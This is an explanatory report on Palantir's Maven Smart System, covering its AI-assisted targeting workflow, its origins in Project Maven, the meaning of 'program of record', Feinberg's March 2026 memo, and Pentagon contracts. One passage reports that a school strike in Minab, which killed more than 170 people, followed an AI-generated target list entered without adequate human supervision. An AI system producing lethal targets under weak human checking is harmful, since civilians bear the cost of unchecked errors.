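# What Program-of-Record Status Means for Palantir's Maven Smart System

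## What Maven Smart System is, and what "program of record" means

Maven Smart System (MSS) is software that the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. It brings data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports onto one screen, uses artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out possible targets, and helps officers decide how to strike them. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported in September 2026 that every US combatant command uses MSS. By then it had more than 100,000 users, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

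The system drew wide attention during Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Nine days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering that MSS become a "program of record" by the end of September. A Reuters report in The Business Standard, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, said the order "locks in long-term use" of Palantir's targeting technology. How much it locks in depends on what the status involves, and the term is less precise than it sounds.

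The armed services (Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip forces. The 11 combatant commands direct those forces in operations. Most commands cover a region, such as Europe or the Middle East, and the others handle a function, such as transport. A commander in the field therefore depends largely on equipment that other organizations buy and maintain.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), headed by Cameron Stanley, spreads data and AI tools across the Defense Department. It dates from 2022, according to GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery from satellites and aircraft. It is an intelligence agency, but a 1996 law cited by Defense Daily also makes it a "combat support agency", so it works for the commands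 as well.

Feinberg's memo ties MSS to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's wider plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services and with allies. His deadline follows the US fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September.

### One target, from detection to strike

Stanley praised the system as a customer in a ten-minute public talk, *Multi-Domain AI*, at AIPCon 9, a conference held by Palantir, the seller. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) dates the talk to 12 March 2026, while *CDAO discusses capabilities and CJADC2 at AIPCon* (2026), from the military's video archive, DVIDS, gives 13 March. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, a former senior defense official called the talk an "extended Palantir commercial" and said it left out the full scope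 of what MSS does. Still, the talk shows the order of the steps.

Users of MSS start with a map that combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other feeds. The military calls this a common operating picture, and users can switch the different kinds of data on and off. Al-Monitor (2026) quoted Aalok Mehta of the CSIS Wadhwani AI Center calling the system "essentially an overlay". The sensors and databases stay where they are, and MSS connects them. Before MSS, Stanley said, a decision-maker had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

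AI models then search the incoming data for things that look like military vehicles, buildings or weapons stockpiles. In one part of the demonstration, Stanley narrowed the possible targets to a single car in a parking lot. Turning such an object into a candidate for attack took three mouse clicks ("left click, right click, left click"), after which the detection moved into a targeting workflow with a column for each kind of decision. Previously, staff moved detections between systems by hand.

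The software then proposes courses of action, identifying which friendly unit or aircraft is best placed to hit the target. According to Klare, it also proposes the direction of attack and the munitions. The user compares the options and passes one on for execution without leaving MSS. After a strike, Klare writes, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. Since late 2024 it has also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, which lets commanders request targets by type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from its work and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

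A person intervenes at least twice in this sequence, once to nominate the detection and once to choose among the proposals. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to The Business Standard. Much of the process around the approval can still be automated. Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, drew on conversations with Palantir representatives and described a setup in which a human approves the target and the system connects everything else, from the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval by phone or tablet.

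The demonstration could not show how carefully people check targets before approving them. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval "could end up just being a mere formality" because people come to rely on the machine's output, which is known as automation bias. A strike on the first day of the Iran campaign lends this worry some support. A US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. By Klare's account, a preliminary assessment from Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, found that intelligence maps did not show that a former military building was now a school, and that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a likelier cause than new technology. Both findings can be true,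 because when a fast system relies on an outdated map, people need to check its targets more slowly. For the campaign as a whole, RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the degree of human oversight "remains unclear".

The claims about speed also need care, because Stanley gave no method of measurement for any of them. In the talk, he said that the sequence on screen once took hours and now takes far less. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), his May testimony to a House subcommittee, he said that targeting timelines had improved "from days into seconds" and that the time to synchronize targeting across the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". These claims may all be true of different tasks, but they don't combine into one figure.

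### From drone video to command tool

MSS grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 with a much narrower purpose. Drones were recording more video than people could watch, and intelligence analysts commonly spent sixteen-hour days in front of the feeds. The Pentagon set up an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team to have computer-vision models screen the video first and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Google worked on the project but dropped out for a time over anti-war objections from its employees (Breaking Defense, 2024). Other companies, including Palantir, continued the work.

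By Stanley's account, the models worked but didn't help much. The team found out why during Scarlet Dragon, an exercise it ran with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The operations center was full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. AI detections arrived quickly, but people then had to copy them from one place to another, which caused delays. "The real issue is workflow," Stanley said in the talk. So the team sent engineers to sit with the units, study how they made decisions, and build software to fit. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, also traces MSS to these exercises and credits frontline Army leaders and a coalition of technology companies with its development.

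The software has since expanded well beyond imagery. It can now search libraries of intelligence reports and write summaries, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The Army War College's podcast War Room lists logistics and disaster relief among the software's uses, and Defense One adds force readiness, supply chains and budget data.

The change that matters most for MSS's official status is its move toward command and control, which means directing forces rather than only knowing where they are. A former senior defense official, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), called shared awareness and command and control "two fundamentally different things" and said that MSS could in theory start to serve both once it became a program of record. The move seems to be well under way in Europe. Stanley's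 testimony describes a project in which CDAO and European Command turned MSS into a command and control system to replace the command's older operations display.

Responsibility for this work was eventually split among three organizations. The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security, the Pentagon's senior intelligence official, managed Project Maven in its early years. Around 2022, the department began to divide most of the work between NGA and the new CDAO, leaving some duties with the undersecretary's office. NGA took operational control of its share in January 2023, later than planned because the fiscal 2023 budget was delayed, according to C4ISRNET (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) reported that NGA took over only parts of the project. All three organizations have said little about the arrangement since.

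### What the status means

"Program of record" is a term of Pentagon practice that appears to have no general definition in US statute. By contrast, the law reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) defines a "major defense acquisition program" as one that the Secretary of Defense expects to cost more than $300 million in research and testing or $1.8 billion in procurement, both in 1990 dollars.

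The usual reference is the glossary of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers. DAU (2021) gives two meanings. The first is a program "as recorded in the current Future Years Defense Program (FYDP)", or as later approved program documents have updated it. If the documents and the FYDP conflict, the FYDP takes precedence. The term "may also refer to" a program that has passed formal initiation, normally at a review called Milestone B, which opens full-scale development. The meanings overlap because a program must have funding planned across the whole FYDP before initiation. The university is now the Warfighting Acquisition University, and its current glossary, WarU, notes that other documents may define the same terms differently.

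Both meanings involve the FYDP, the Pentagon's five-year plan of forces and spending, which the law requires the Secretary of Defense to send to Congress (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2018). Its basic unit is the "program element", a coded entry that groups the people, equipment and money behind one capability. Unlike the plan's other internal codes, program element codes appear in the budget documents that Congress receives (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Outsiders can therefore track a program's spending from year to year much more easily if it has its own element than if it is funded within another program's element.

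In practice, a program of record usually has its own budget line and an office with a manager who answers for cost, schedule and performance. It is usually based on an approved statement of what the military needs and comes with a long-term plan for upkeep and training. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at CSET, thinks upkeep and training are the main point. She told DefenseScoop that the services' work on training and maintenance does not "really kick off until they see that something is a program of record".

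Program-of-record status is not a contract. Palantir had held a contract for MSS since May 2024, nearly two years before Feinberg's memo, and the FYDP does not oblige anyone to buy from a particular company.

Program-of-record status also doesn't guarantee money. The five-year plan sets out what the Pentagon intends to spend, and only its first year becomes a budget request, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress then decides what to appropriate. The Secretary of Defense can also revise the plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that MSS would be "in as permanent a position as a program can get" within the department. She was right that programs with a line in the plan tend to keep it, but the definition doesn't require that.

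### The program of record of 2023

Palantir said in a September 2024 press release that Project Maven had moved to NGA in 2023, "where it became a Program of Record called Maven". If that is correct, Feinberg ordered something in 2026 that had already happened.

The most likely explanation is that the two designations cover different things with nearly the same name. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) quotes NGA's announcement, which concerned "NGA Maven" and took effect on 7 November 2023. The announcement gave the purpose as maturing "geospatial artificial intelligence capability", which is the image-analysis side of the old project. Earlier that year, DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate ‘Maven’ AI capabilities into workflows* (2023) called Maven the department's flagship computer vision effort. ExecutiveGov's *Vice Adm.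 Frank Whitworth on NGA Maven, GEOINT AI* also describes a program that helps analysts detect and extract objects in video and imagery. One of the aims in NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* is to share detections with partners "for use in their existing tools", which would include MSS.

Later events fit this reading. In May 2024, half a year after NGA's designation took effect, the Army awarded Palantir a contract for what Thropp (2024) reported as the Maven Smart System "prototype", an odd word for an established program. A year later, NGA paid Palantir $28 million to give its own analysts wider access to MSS, according to MeriTalk (2025). NGA would have had less reason to do that if its program of record already included the software for everyone. In May 2026, Stanley was still telling Congress that the department was "elevating" MSS into a "department-wide" program of record.

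The two overlapped, however. Palantir's release also says that NGA's Maven supplied cloud infrastructure and software, as well as AI, to CDAO's work on CJADC2. Feinberg's memo moves the administration, oversight and support of MSS from NGA to CDAO, so NGA seems to have run a large part of MSS while MSS had no place of its own in the department's long-term plan. An intelligence agency's program for finding objects in pictures was poorly suited to managing software that commanders now use to plan strikes and move supplies, and the arrangement gave the services little reason to budget for training on that software.

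This inference from scattered statements is unconfirmed. When DefenseScoop asked NGA how the 2026 transition differed from the one in 2023, NGA referred the question to the Pentagon, where an official refused to comment, citing operations security. The future of NGA's own program is also not public. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that on her reading of the memo the NGA program would not change, but she added, "let's both check."

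## What the March 2026 memo orders, and by when

Feinberg signed the memo on 9 March 2026 and addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders and military commanders. Reuters reviewed a copy and first reported on it on 20 March, according to GovCon Wire's *Pentagon to Designate Palantir Maven AI as Program of Record*. Aaj News' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026) carries the text of the Reuters report. Bloomberg had also seen the memo and quoted from it a day later in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). DefenseScoop then obtained all four pages and used them in two long articles.

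The Pentagon does not appear to have published the text since. When DefenseScoop mentioned the directive in October and November, it linked to its own April story rather than a government document. Outsiders therefore know the orders only through what three newsrooms quoted or summarized.

Where the quotations overlap, they match almost word for word, which is a good reason to trust them. But they stop in different places, and in one case this changes the meaning. Reuters quoted Feinberg as wanting to make AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone of our strategy", which sounds like American strategy as a whole. DefenseScoop's longer quotation shows that he meant the strategy for CJADC2, the plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders. He was also describing AI-enabled decision-making in general, not MSS, although later coverage has tended to call MSS the cornerstone.

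The memo followed a review that Feinberg ordered on 14 August 2025, when he gave Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, 120 days to recommend a way forward for MSS and for Advana, the department's data platform. The same directive moved CDAO out of the deputy secretary's office and put it under Michael, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Pentagon’s AI Transition Puts Emil Michael on 120-Day Clock*. The deadline was in mid-December. Michael's recommendation is not public, but the March memo probably resulted from it, and it gave Michael's organization most of the work.

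### The tasks and their dates

DefenseScoop reported that the memo contains almost two dozen explicit directions for department officials to carry out by the end of September. Only a few are public.

| Task | Responsible office | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Move the oversight, administration and support of MSS from NGA to a "CDAO MSS Program Office" | Undersecretariats for research and engineering and for intelligence and security | 30 days for oversight, or about 8 April; the rest by 30 September |
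| Take over from NGA as authorizing official for MSS and its commercial cloud infrastructure | Undersecretariat for research and engineering | 30 September |
| Move all MSS contracts to the Army Enterprise Agreement | The Army, for future contracting with Palantir | 30 September |
| Write a CJADC2 Acceleration Plan | Emil Michael | For Feinberg's "immediate review"; no reported date |
| Adjust the dates of any task that would harm delivery of MSS to its users | Undersecretariat for research and engineering | As needed |
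| Complete the transition to a program of record | All the offices with tasks | 30 September 2026 |

The 30-day figure comes from Reuters. DefenseScoop's account of the same handover gave only the September date. The two accounts are consistent if oversight was to move first. Feinberg could transfer formal responsibility for the program with a signature, but handing over the daily work of running a system with tens of thousands of users takes longer. No report gives a separate date for the contracts or for the change of authorizing official (the person who accepts a system's security risk and permits it to run), so the general deadline presumably applies to both.

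Feinberg was directing the department to buy through the Army Enterprise Agreement, a contract the Army already had with Palantir. The reported passages do not call for a new competition among suppliers.

Most of the authority goes to Michael, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. CDAO, which will run the program, reports to his undersecretariat. The undersecretariat also accepts the system's security risk and can change the timetable, and Michael himself writes the plan for where MSS should eventually belong. Putting one organization in charge achieves the "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management" that Feinberg promised. It also puts the people who must deliver MSS quickly under the same official as the people who decide whether it is safe to run. This was already partly true at NGA, which both administered and authorized the system.

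The most important qualification to the September deadline is that the undersecretariat can change the timetable. If it finds that a task will "negatively impact delivery of MSS capability to the warfighter", it is to make "necessary adjustments to the timelines" on Feinberg's behalf. The condition is fairly narrow, since it concerns harm to the people using the software, and late paperwork alone would not obviously meet it. But the undersecretariat decides whether the condition applies, and no reported passage requires it to consult Feinberg again or announce a change. The condition had practical importance because Feinberg signed the memo in the second week of the campaign against Iran, when commanders were using MSS every day to find and strike targets, and any transfer of accounts, servers or contracts carried some risk of interrupting that work.

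DefenseScoop expected MSS to have its own funding line and a place in the FYDP once the transition was complete. Fiscal 2027 began the day after the deadline, and the Pentagon's request for that year already included money to expand access to MSS.

### Support, compulsory use and rival systems

Headlines in March described the Pentagon as adopting MSS as its "core" system. That could mean Feinberg ordered the department to pay for MSS and support it wherever the forces want it, ordered every service to use it, or ordered the services to retire competing systems. A naval headquarters with its own ship-tracking software, for example, could carry on as before if the Pentagon only funded MSS, but its staff would have to rebuild their routines if the Pentagon shut the older software down.

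The quoted text clearly supports an order to fund and support MSS. Feinberg wrote that the new status would provide "stable funding and resourcing" for "deliberate, sustained development and enterprise-wide integration". He also wanted to turn MSS from "a promising initiative into an enduring, joint, and fully supported capability". In military usage, "joint" means involving more than one service, and "enterprise-wide" means across the whole department. Both words describe who the system is for without requiring anyone to use it.

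The Reuters report comes closest to describing compulsory use when it says the designation would streamline the adoption of Maven "across all arms of the military". It is doubtful that Feinberg wrote those words. Free Malaysia Today's copy of the report puts the sentence in quotation marks, but Aaj News's copy gives it as the reporter's paraphrase. The copies differ in the same way on the sentence about the Army handling future contracts, so an editor probably added the marks to both. DefenseScoop quotes the memo directly as saying the designation will "streamline acquisition", which is about buying the software. Even if the adoption sentence does come from the memo, it means making adoption easier for units that want MSS, not requiring units to use it.

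DefenseScoop describes the directions as instructions to several undersecretariats and to "certain department officials". Every task that has become public concerns running, securing, buying or planning the system, and none requires the Navy or the Air Force to adopt it in their headquarters. The new status may still push the services to act, as Probasco expects, since officers who plan budgets pay attention to what the deputy secretary wants. But the services keep some choice about how widely and how quickly they adopt the system.

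The Marine Corps has greatly widened access to Maven. Its new licensing arrangement took effect on 1 October, the day after the deadline, which suggests a connection. However, the service announced the change in its own administrative message, and neither it nor the Pentagon immediately answered a question about what had prompted the change, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

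No quoted passage of the memo orders anyone to retire a rival system. In September 2026, Stanley said that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that personnel used to analyze data, according to Defense One. The account mentions no order behind this, and commands seem to have made at least some of the replacements on their own initiative, as with European Command's older operations display. Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies around the world, told DefenseScoop weeks after receiving the memo that MSS was one of several tools it used, which suggests that the memo had not told commands to get rid of the others.

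This account relies on the parts of the memo that reporters chose to describe. Well over half of the directions remain unreported, and one of them could go further, perhaps by requiring every service to use a single company's software. It seems unlikely that three newsrooms would have overlooked such an order, since it would have been the biggest news in the memo, but we can't rule it out without the full text.

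### The CJADC2 Acceleration Plan

The plan that Feinberg's memo asks Michael to write could eventually affect rival systems. CJADC2 is an aim that the services and several Pentagon offices have pursued through separate projects, with no one manager in charge of all of them. Feinberg wrote that the department had to "re-focus the management" of this work, and he wanted a plan "to rationalize governance and accelerate" it. In a large bureaucracy, "rationalize" commonly means merging or ending things that overlap.

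Michael was to assess the "scope, feasibility, and necessity" of appointing a CJADC2 Direct Reporting Program Manager, who would answer directly to the department's top leadership. Ordinary program managers report through the acquisition offices of a service or agency, where a dispute between, for example, the Army and the Air Force over whose software to use can go unresolved for a long time. Feinberg said the new manager would "oversee, rationalize, and accelerate CJADC2 efforts Department-wide". A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the idea would "force some much-needed priority calls" and supply accountability that seemed to have been missing, but that everything would depend on execution.

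Michael also had to consider whether MSS should move "under a potential CJADC2 Program Office as its permanent home". CDAO is therefore a temporary home, at least on paper, and its MSS Program Office leads the program until Feinberg approves the plan. MSS might then move again. Two moves within a year or two would be awkward for a program whose new status is supposed to bring stability, but the arrangement let Feinberg take MSS away from NGA immediately, without first deciding who should run command and control for the entire department.

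Pentagon leaders had a similar idea earlier in 2026, according to DefenseScoop. They wanted to set up an Enterprise Command and Control (C2) Program Office, which would combine MSS with CDAO's Edge Data Mesh, a system for sharing data with units in the field, into an "Enterprise C2 Suite." The suite would be a new program of record. If the department went ahead, the MSS program of record could become a step toward a larger one, with Palantir's software as one component.

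It is not publicly known whether Michael delivered the plan or whether Feinberg approved it. On 14 May, two months after the memo, Stanley told Congress that the department "will evaluate" centralizing CJADC2 efforts as part of the MSS transition, so the question was still open then. Feinberg had wanted to review the plan immediately, but in August, five months after the memo, a Pentagon official said that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

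One officer's job titles suggest otherwise. Army Colonel Molly Solsbury is the program director whose appointment DefenseScoop reported in August, but AIAA's *Col Molly Solsbury 2026*, a biography from an aerospace professional society, calls her director of a "CJADC2 Enterprise Program Office" within CDAO. Anonymous sources told DefenseScoop that she was also steering work related to the proposed Enterprise Command and Control office. Someone had evidently begun to build the larger organization, or at least to use its name. But an office can have a name and a director before anyone approves its mandate, and the official biography, CDAO's *Colonel Melissa (Molly) Solsbury*, mentions only MSS. It says she works with the services to expand and integrate the software. It does not mention cost, schedule or performance, which the manager of a program of record would normally be responsible for.

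### How the commands answered

In the weeks after the memo, DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands whether they had received it and whether the transition could disrupt their use of MSS. Northern Command, Transportation Command, Special Operations Command and Space Command confirmed that they had received it. Only two of the four commented on the transition's effects.

Northern Command, which defends North America, was enthusiastic about the new status, which it saw as a way to get long-term resources and extend its own use of the system. Its spokesperson said that it was taking part in the planning and expected "no challenges or disruptions to current operations". Transportation Command said only that it had no concerns. Both were among the five commands that Palantir named in 2024 as the first to work under its MSS contract, so they knew the software well.

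The other responses gave almost no information. Special Operations Command had no further comment, and Space Command referred the remaining questions to the Pentagon. Indo-Pacific Command had nothing to provide. Southern Command said it did not discuss internal memos but was committed to advanced technology. Central, European, Africa, Strategic and Cyber Commands referred DefenseScoop to the Pentagon, where a spokesperson declined to comment, citing operational security. Palantir also referred questions to the Pentagon.

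The two reassuring answers are weak evidence about the risk of disruption. Central Command, which was running the air campaign against Iran, had the most to lose from an interruption, and it did not answer. Northern Command's statement was a forecast, made before most of the work was done.

People outside the department were more worried about the pace. Probasco said the timeline "does feel aggressive for a program that has grown so substantially so quickly". A former senior defense official suspected that the rush had left security flaws, and asked how the department knew the system was as secure as it should be. The former official named no specific flaw, and outsiders could not judge because the Pentagon stayed silent. The appeal to operational security is also hard to accept in full, because a command can say whether it expects a change of program office to cause trouble without telling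 an enemy anything useful, as Northern Command and Transportation Command showed.

### After the deadline

As of early December 2026, no official appears to have said publicly whether MSS became a program of record by 30 September.

On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Stanley and James Mazol, Michael's deputy, spoke about MSS at a conference. Their undersecretariat was responsible for most of the transition, and this was the last good opportunity to announce its completion before the deadline. They discussed the growth in users, the strikes on Iran and the shortage of secure computing power. Harper's report on the event mentioned Feinberg's order as background but didn't say that anyone had completed it. Two officials keen to promote the system might have been expected to mention such an important milestone if they had already reached it, but a good deal of administrative work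 finishes in the last week of a fiscal year.

On 13 November the department renamed the office in charge, CDAO, the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). The change followed a September executive order from President Trump requiring federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". In its announcement, reprinted in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the department promised that existing programs would continue "uninterrupted". It listed MSS among the digital programs the office supports but did not call it a program of record. Stanley said that the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", but that describes the office in general and doesn't settle the status of MSS.

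The most recent account, Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (24 November 2026), placed MSS under SIO and described Feinberg's order as a directive to mature the platform into a formal program of record. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who its program director was. An anonymous source said that Solsbury no longer held the post, less than four months after DefenseScoop had reported the appointment, and that several other senior positions were empty. The office had also removed all but its two top officials from its public list of leaders. Savan Kong, formerly the department's chief experience officer, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". The uncertainty is particularly awkward because program-of-record status normally brings a named and accountable manager.

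At least part of the transition has taken place. CDAO had a program director for MSS by August, and its successor was responsible for the system in November, which is broadly what Feinberg ordered. It is less clear whether the undersecretariat has taken over as authorizing official and whether all the contracts have moved. The department may have finished everything on time without announcing it, just as it did not announce the order when it was issued, or the undersecretariat may have used its power under the memo to extend some of the dates.

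Statements from the spring don't help to decide between these. Within weeks of the memo, Probasco called MSS "what is now a program", and Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight spoke of the designation as something that had already happened, but both were reacting to the order. Any later article that calls the status official based on the March memo has the same weakness, since Feinberg was setting a date for the change, not reporting that it had occurred. The fiscal 2028 budget request, due in early 2027, may provide better evidence if it gives MSS its own funding line.

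## How Maven was bought before, and how it is bought now

Feinberg ordered all MSS contracts moved to the Army Enterprise Agreement, a change CDAO had already begun. In November 2025, more than three months before his memo, CDAO used the agreement to place the largest single order for MSS on public record. Until then, the Pentagon had paid for Palantir's work through a prototype agreement, research contracts and two licensing contracts, which differed in who could use them and for what.

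Accounts of these deals often disagree about who the buyer was, because different organizations can sign a contract, pay for it, and use the software. Army Contracting Command signed the main MSS contract, CDAO funded it, and the combatant commands got the licenses, so reporters have reasonably called it both an Army contract and a CDAO contract.

### Prototype agreements, research contracts and indefinite-delivery contracts

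An "other transaction" is an agreement that the Pentagon makes outside most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchases. The Pentagon uses it mostly to have a company build and test a prototype. Only the office that signs the agreement can buy under it, and only for work on that prototype. If the office chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the office can give the company a production contract without a new competition.

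MSS reached production this way. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contract records, reproduces the government's description of the May 2024 contract as a "production follow-on" to a successful other transaction. The description doesn't identify the earlier agreement or give its price. It mentions a prototype user interface as part of the new contract, which may be why the Pentagon announced the whole purchase as a "prototype". *Palantir Wins $480 Million Army Contract For Maven AI Technology* (Chowdhry, 2024) reported a separate $33 million other transaction between CDAO and Palantir. Under that agreement, Palantir was to connect tools from the government and other companies to a data environment that the government owns and Palantir operates.

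A research contract follows the ordinary regulation and pays for a defined piece of work up to a set date, when the work stops unless the two sides extend the contract or sign a new one. Other offices can contribute money but can't place orders, so the work can grow only through a formal modification. Defense Daily (2023) reprinted the notice of one such modification to a Palantir contract for AI research. On 30 March 2023 the Army added $60.0 million to the contract, with an end date of 28 September, and immediately committed $42.5 million from its research budget.

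An indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract suits a buyer that doesn't yet know how much it will need. Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions* describes this type of contract as a master agreement under which government offices place orders as needs arise. The contract's terms set which offices may order, the maximum total value of orders, and the last date for placing them. Work on existing orders may continue after that date.

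The government commits very little money when it signs such a contract. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For May. 29, 2024* (2024), the daily list that announced the MSS award, also included ten Defense Threat Reduction Agency contracts with a shared ceiling of $4 billion. The agency committed $500,000 at the outset, a guaranteed minimum of $50,000 for each contract, and left the rest to later orders. It had received 27 offers for the work, while the Army received one for MSS.

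### Palantir's awards in order

Most of the values below are ceilings, so adding them up would greatly overstate what the Pentagon has spent.

| Date | Buyer | Value | Users covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Army Research Laboratory | Up to $229 million over one year, extending a $99.9 million contract from July | All services, the Joint Staff and special forces |
| September 2023 | Army | Up to $250 million over three years | Combatant commands, services, intelligence agencies and special forces |
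| May 2024 | CDAO, through Army Contracting Command | Up to $480 million over five years | Five combatant commands and the Joint Staff |
| September 2024 | Army Research Laboratory | Up to $99.8 million over five years | All five services |
| 2025 | NGA | $28 million | NGA's own analysts |
| May 2025 | CDAO, through Army Contracting Command | $795 million more on the May 2024 ceiling, for a total of $1.275 billion | Expected new users |
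| July 2025 | Army | Up to $10 billion over ten years, for all Palantir products | The Army and other Defense Department agencies |
| September 2025 | Marine Corps | Not announced | All Marines |
| November 2025 | CDAO, through the Army Enterprise Agreement | $252.5 million, later $270.1 million | Not specified |
| January 2026 | Army, through the Army Enterprise Agreement | $3.2 million | Not specified |

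The 2022 and 2023 awards are the hardest to tie to Maven, because the official notices mention only research on artificial intelligence and machine learning. The awards probably paid for at least some Maven work, since the Army contracting office that made them, in Adelphi, Maryland, later signed both 2024 contracts for MSS. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) also reported that Palantir had been developing the prototype and testing it with a limited number of operators before production began.

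Official notices support the existence of the 2022 contract but not its full value. C4ISRNet's *Palantir wins Army Research Lab contract extension worth $229 million* attributes the figure to Palantir. GovCon Wire's *Palantir Secures $229M Military AI Tech Contract Extension With Army Research Lab* describes the extension as an addendum to the July contract. The Army's notices cover two modifications to what appears to be the same contract, one for $10.1 million, which Defense Daily reprinted, and the $60.0 million change of March 2023. The final end date of September 2023 fits a one-year extension, but the two modifications total only about $70 million. Other modifications may account for the rest, or the Army may never have used it.

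The evidence for 2023 is better. The notice in Defense Daily gives the same $250 million figure that Palantir announced, and ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir Secures Potential $250M Army Contract to Support AI/ML Development* lists the intended users. The award was an indefinite-delivery research contract with an estimated completion date of 25 September 2026. If the Army kept to that date, the contract expired five days before Feinberg's deadline.

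The $480 million contract of May 2024 moved MSS from experiments into regular use. It covered Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation Commands, and the Joint Staff. Albon reports that Shannon Clark, Palantir's head of defense growth, told reporters that users would range from analysts on remote islands to leaders at the Pentagon. CDAO's first order was for $153 million, according to Chowdhry.

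However, HigherGov lists that contract as open to a single agency, and the services needed another way to get Maven. In September 2024, the Army Research Laboratory gave them one with a contract for user licenses, software support and hardware. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System* reported that the contract covered the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. The official notice in Defense Daily confirms the $99.8 million value and, unlike the notices for the laboratory's earlier awards, names MSS. Palantir won another Army contract that month for almost the same amount, $99.2 million, to research "User Centered Machine Learning". The notice for that contract in Defense Daily doesn't connect it to Maven, so the table leaves it out.

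The laboratory used a commercial solutions opening, according to HigherGov's *Tradewinds Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2024). In this procedure, the government describes a need and companies propose commercial products to meet it. The simplified rules are meant partly to attract companies new to federal work, but Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) found that Palantir, already a large contractor, received 40% of the unclassified money the Pentagon committed this way in fiscal 2025. Palantir's share was only $27 million, and most of it came from a single CDAO award.

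In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the main contract by $795 million because it expected many more military users, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). The end date stayed in late May 2029 (Maher, *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, 2025), so the increase made room for faster buying within the same contract period.

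The Marine Corps then bought a license for its whole force, from frontline units to support bases. It announced the deal on 10 September 2025 in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025) but did not give a price. The Army Research Laboratory was a partner in the purchase, so the Marines may have used the laboratory's 2024 contract even though the Army had signed its new agreement with Palantir six weeks earlier.

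### The Army Enterprise Agreement

The Army awarded the agreement on 31 July 2025, and the Pentagon's contract notice followed in August. It is an indefinite-delivery contract for Palantir's commercial products, not only MSS, with a ceiling of $10 billion and a term of up to ten years. According to the U.S. Army (2025), it merged 75 contracts into one. Palantir was the main contractor on 15 of them and a subcontractor on the other 60, as Danielle Moyer of Army Contracting Command explained in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025).

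The Army expected to save money through discounts that grow with the volume it buys, though the announcement gave no rates. It also expected to save by buying directly, which avoids the fees that resellers and main contractors add for passing on other companies' software. The U.S. Army's *Smarter Acquisition* estimated that the service's first enterprise contracts could save up to $5.3 billion over their lifetimes. That figure is a projection covering several suppliers, so it doesn't show what the Palantir agreement has saved.

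The agreement also changes how the Army specifies a purchase. Previously, Moyer said, the Army might ask for a whole capability and receive a package that included tools it didn't need. Under the agreement, buyers choose from a list of products and services with separate unit prices, which Moyer compared to an "a la carte menu". Each program pays for its own orders, according to Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Consolidates Software Buying Under $10B Deal With Palantir* (2025).

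The Army must buy a guaranteed minimum, but Moyer didn't disclose the amount. Federal Compass lists a $52 million order dated the day of the award, which may have covered the minimum. Beyond that, Moyer said, the Army could leave for a better deal "without any repercussions". The contract doesn't oblige anyone to keep ordering, but a headquarters that runs its daily operations on MSS would still have to replace it.

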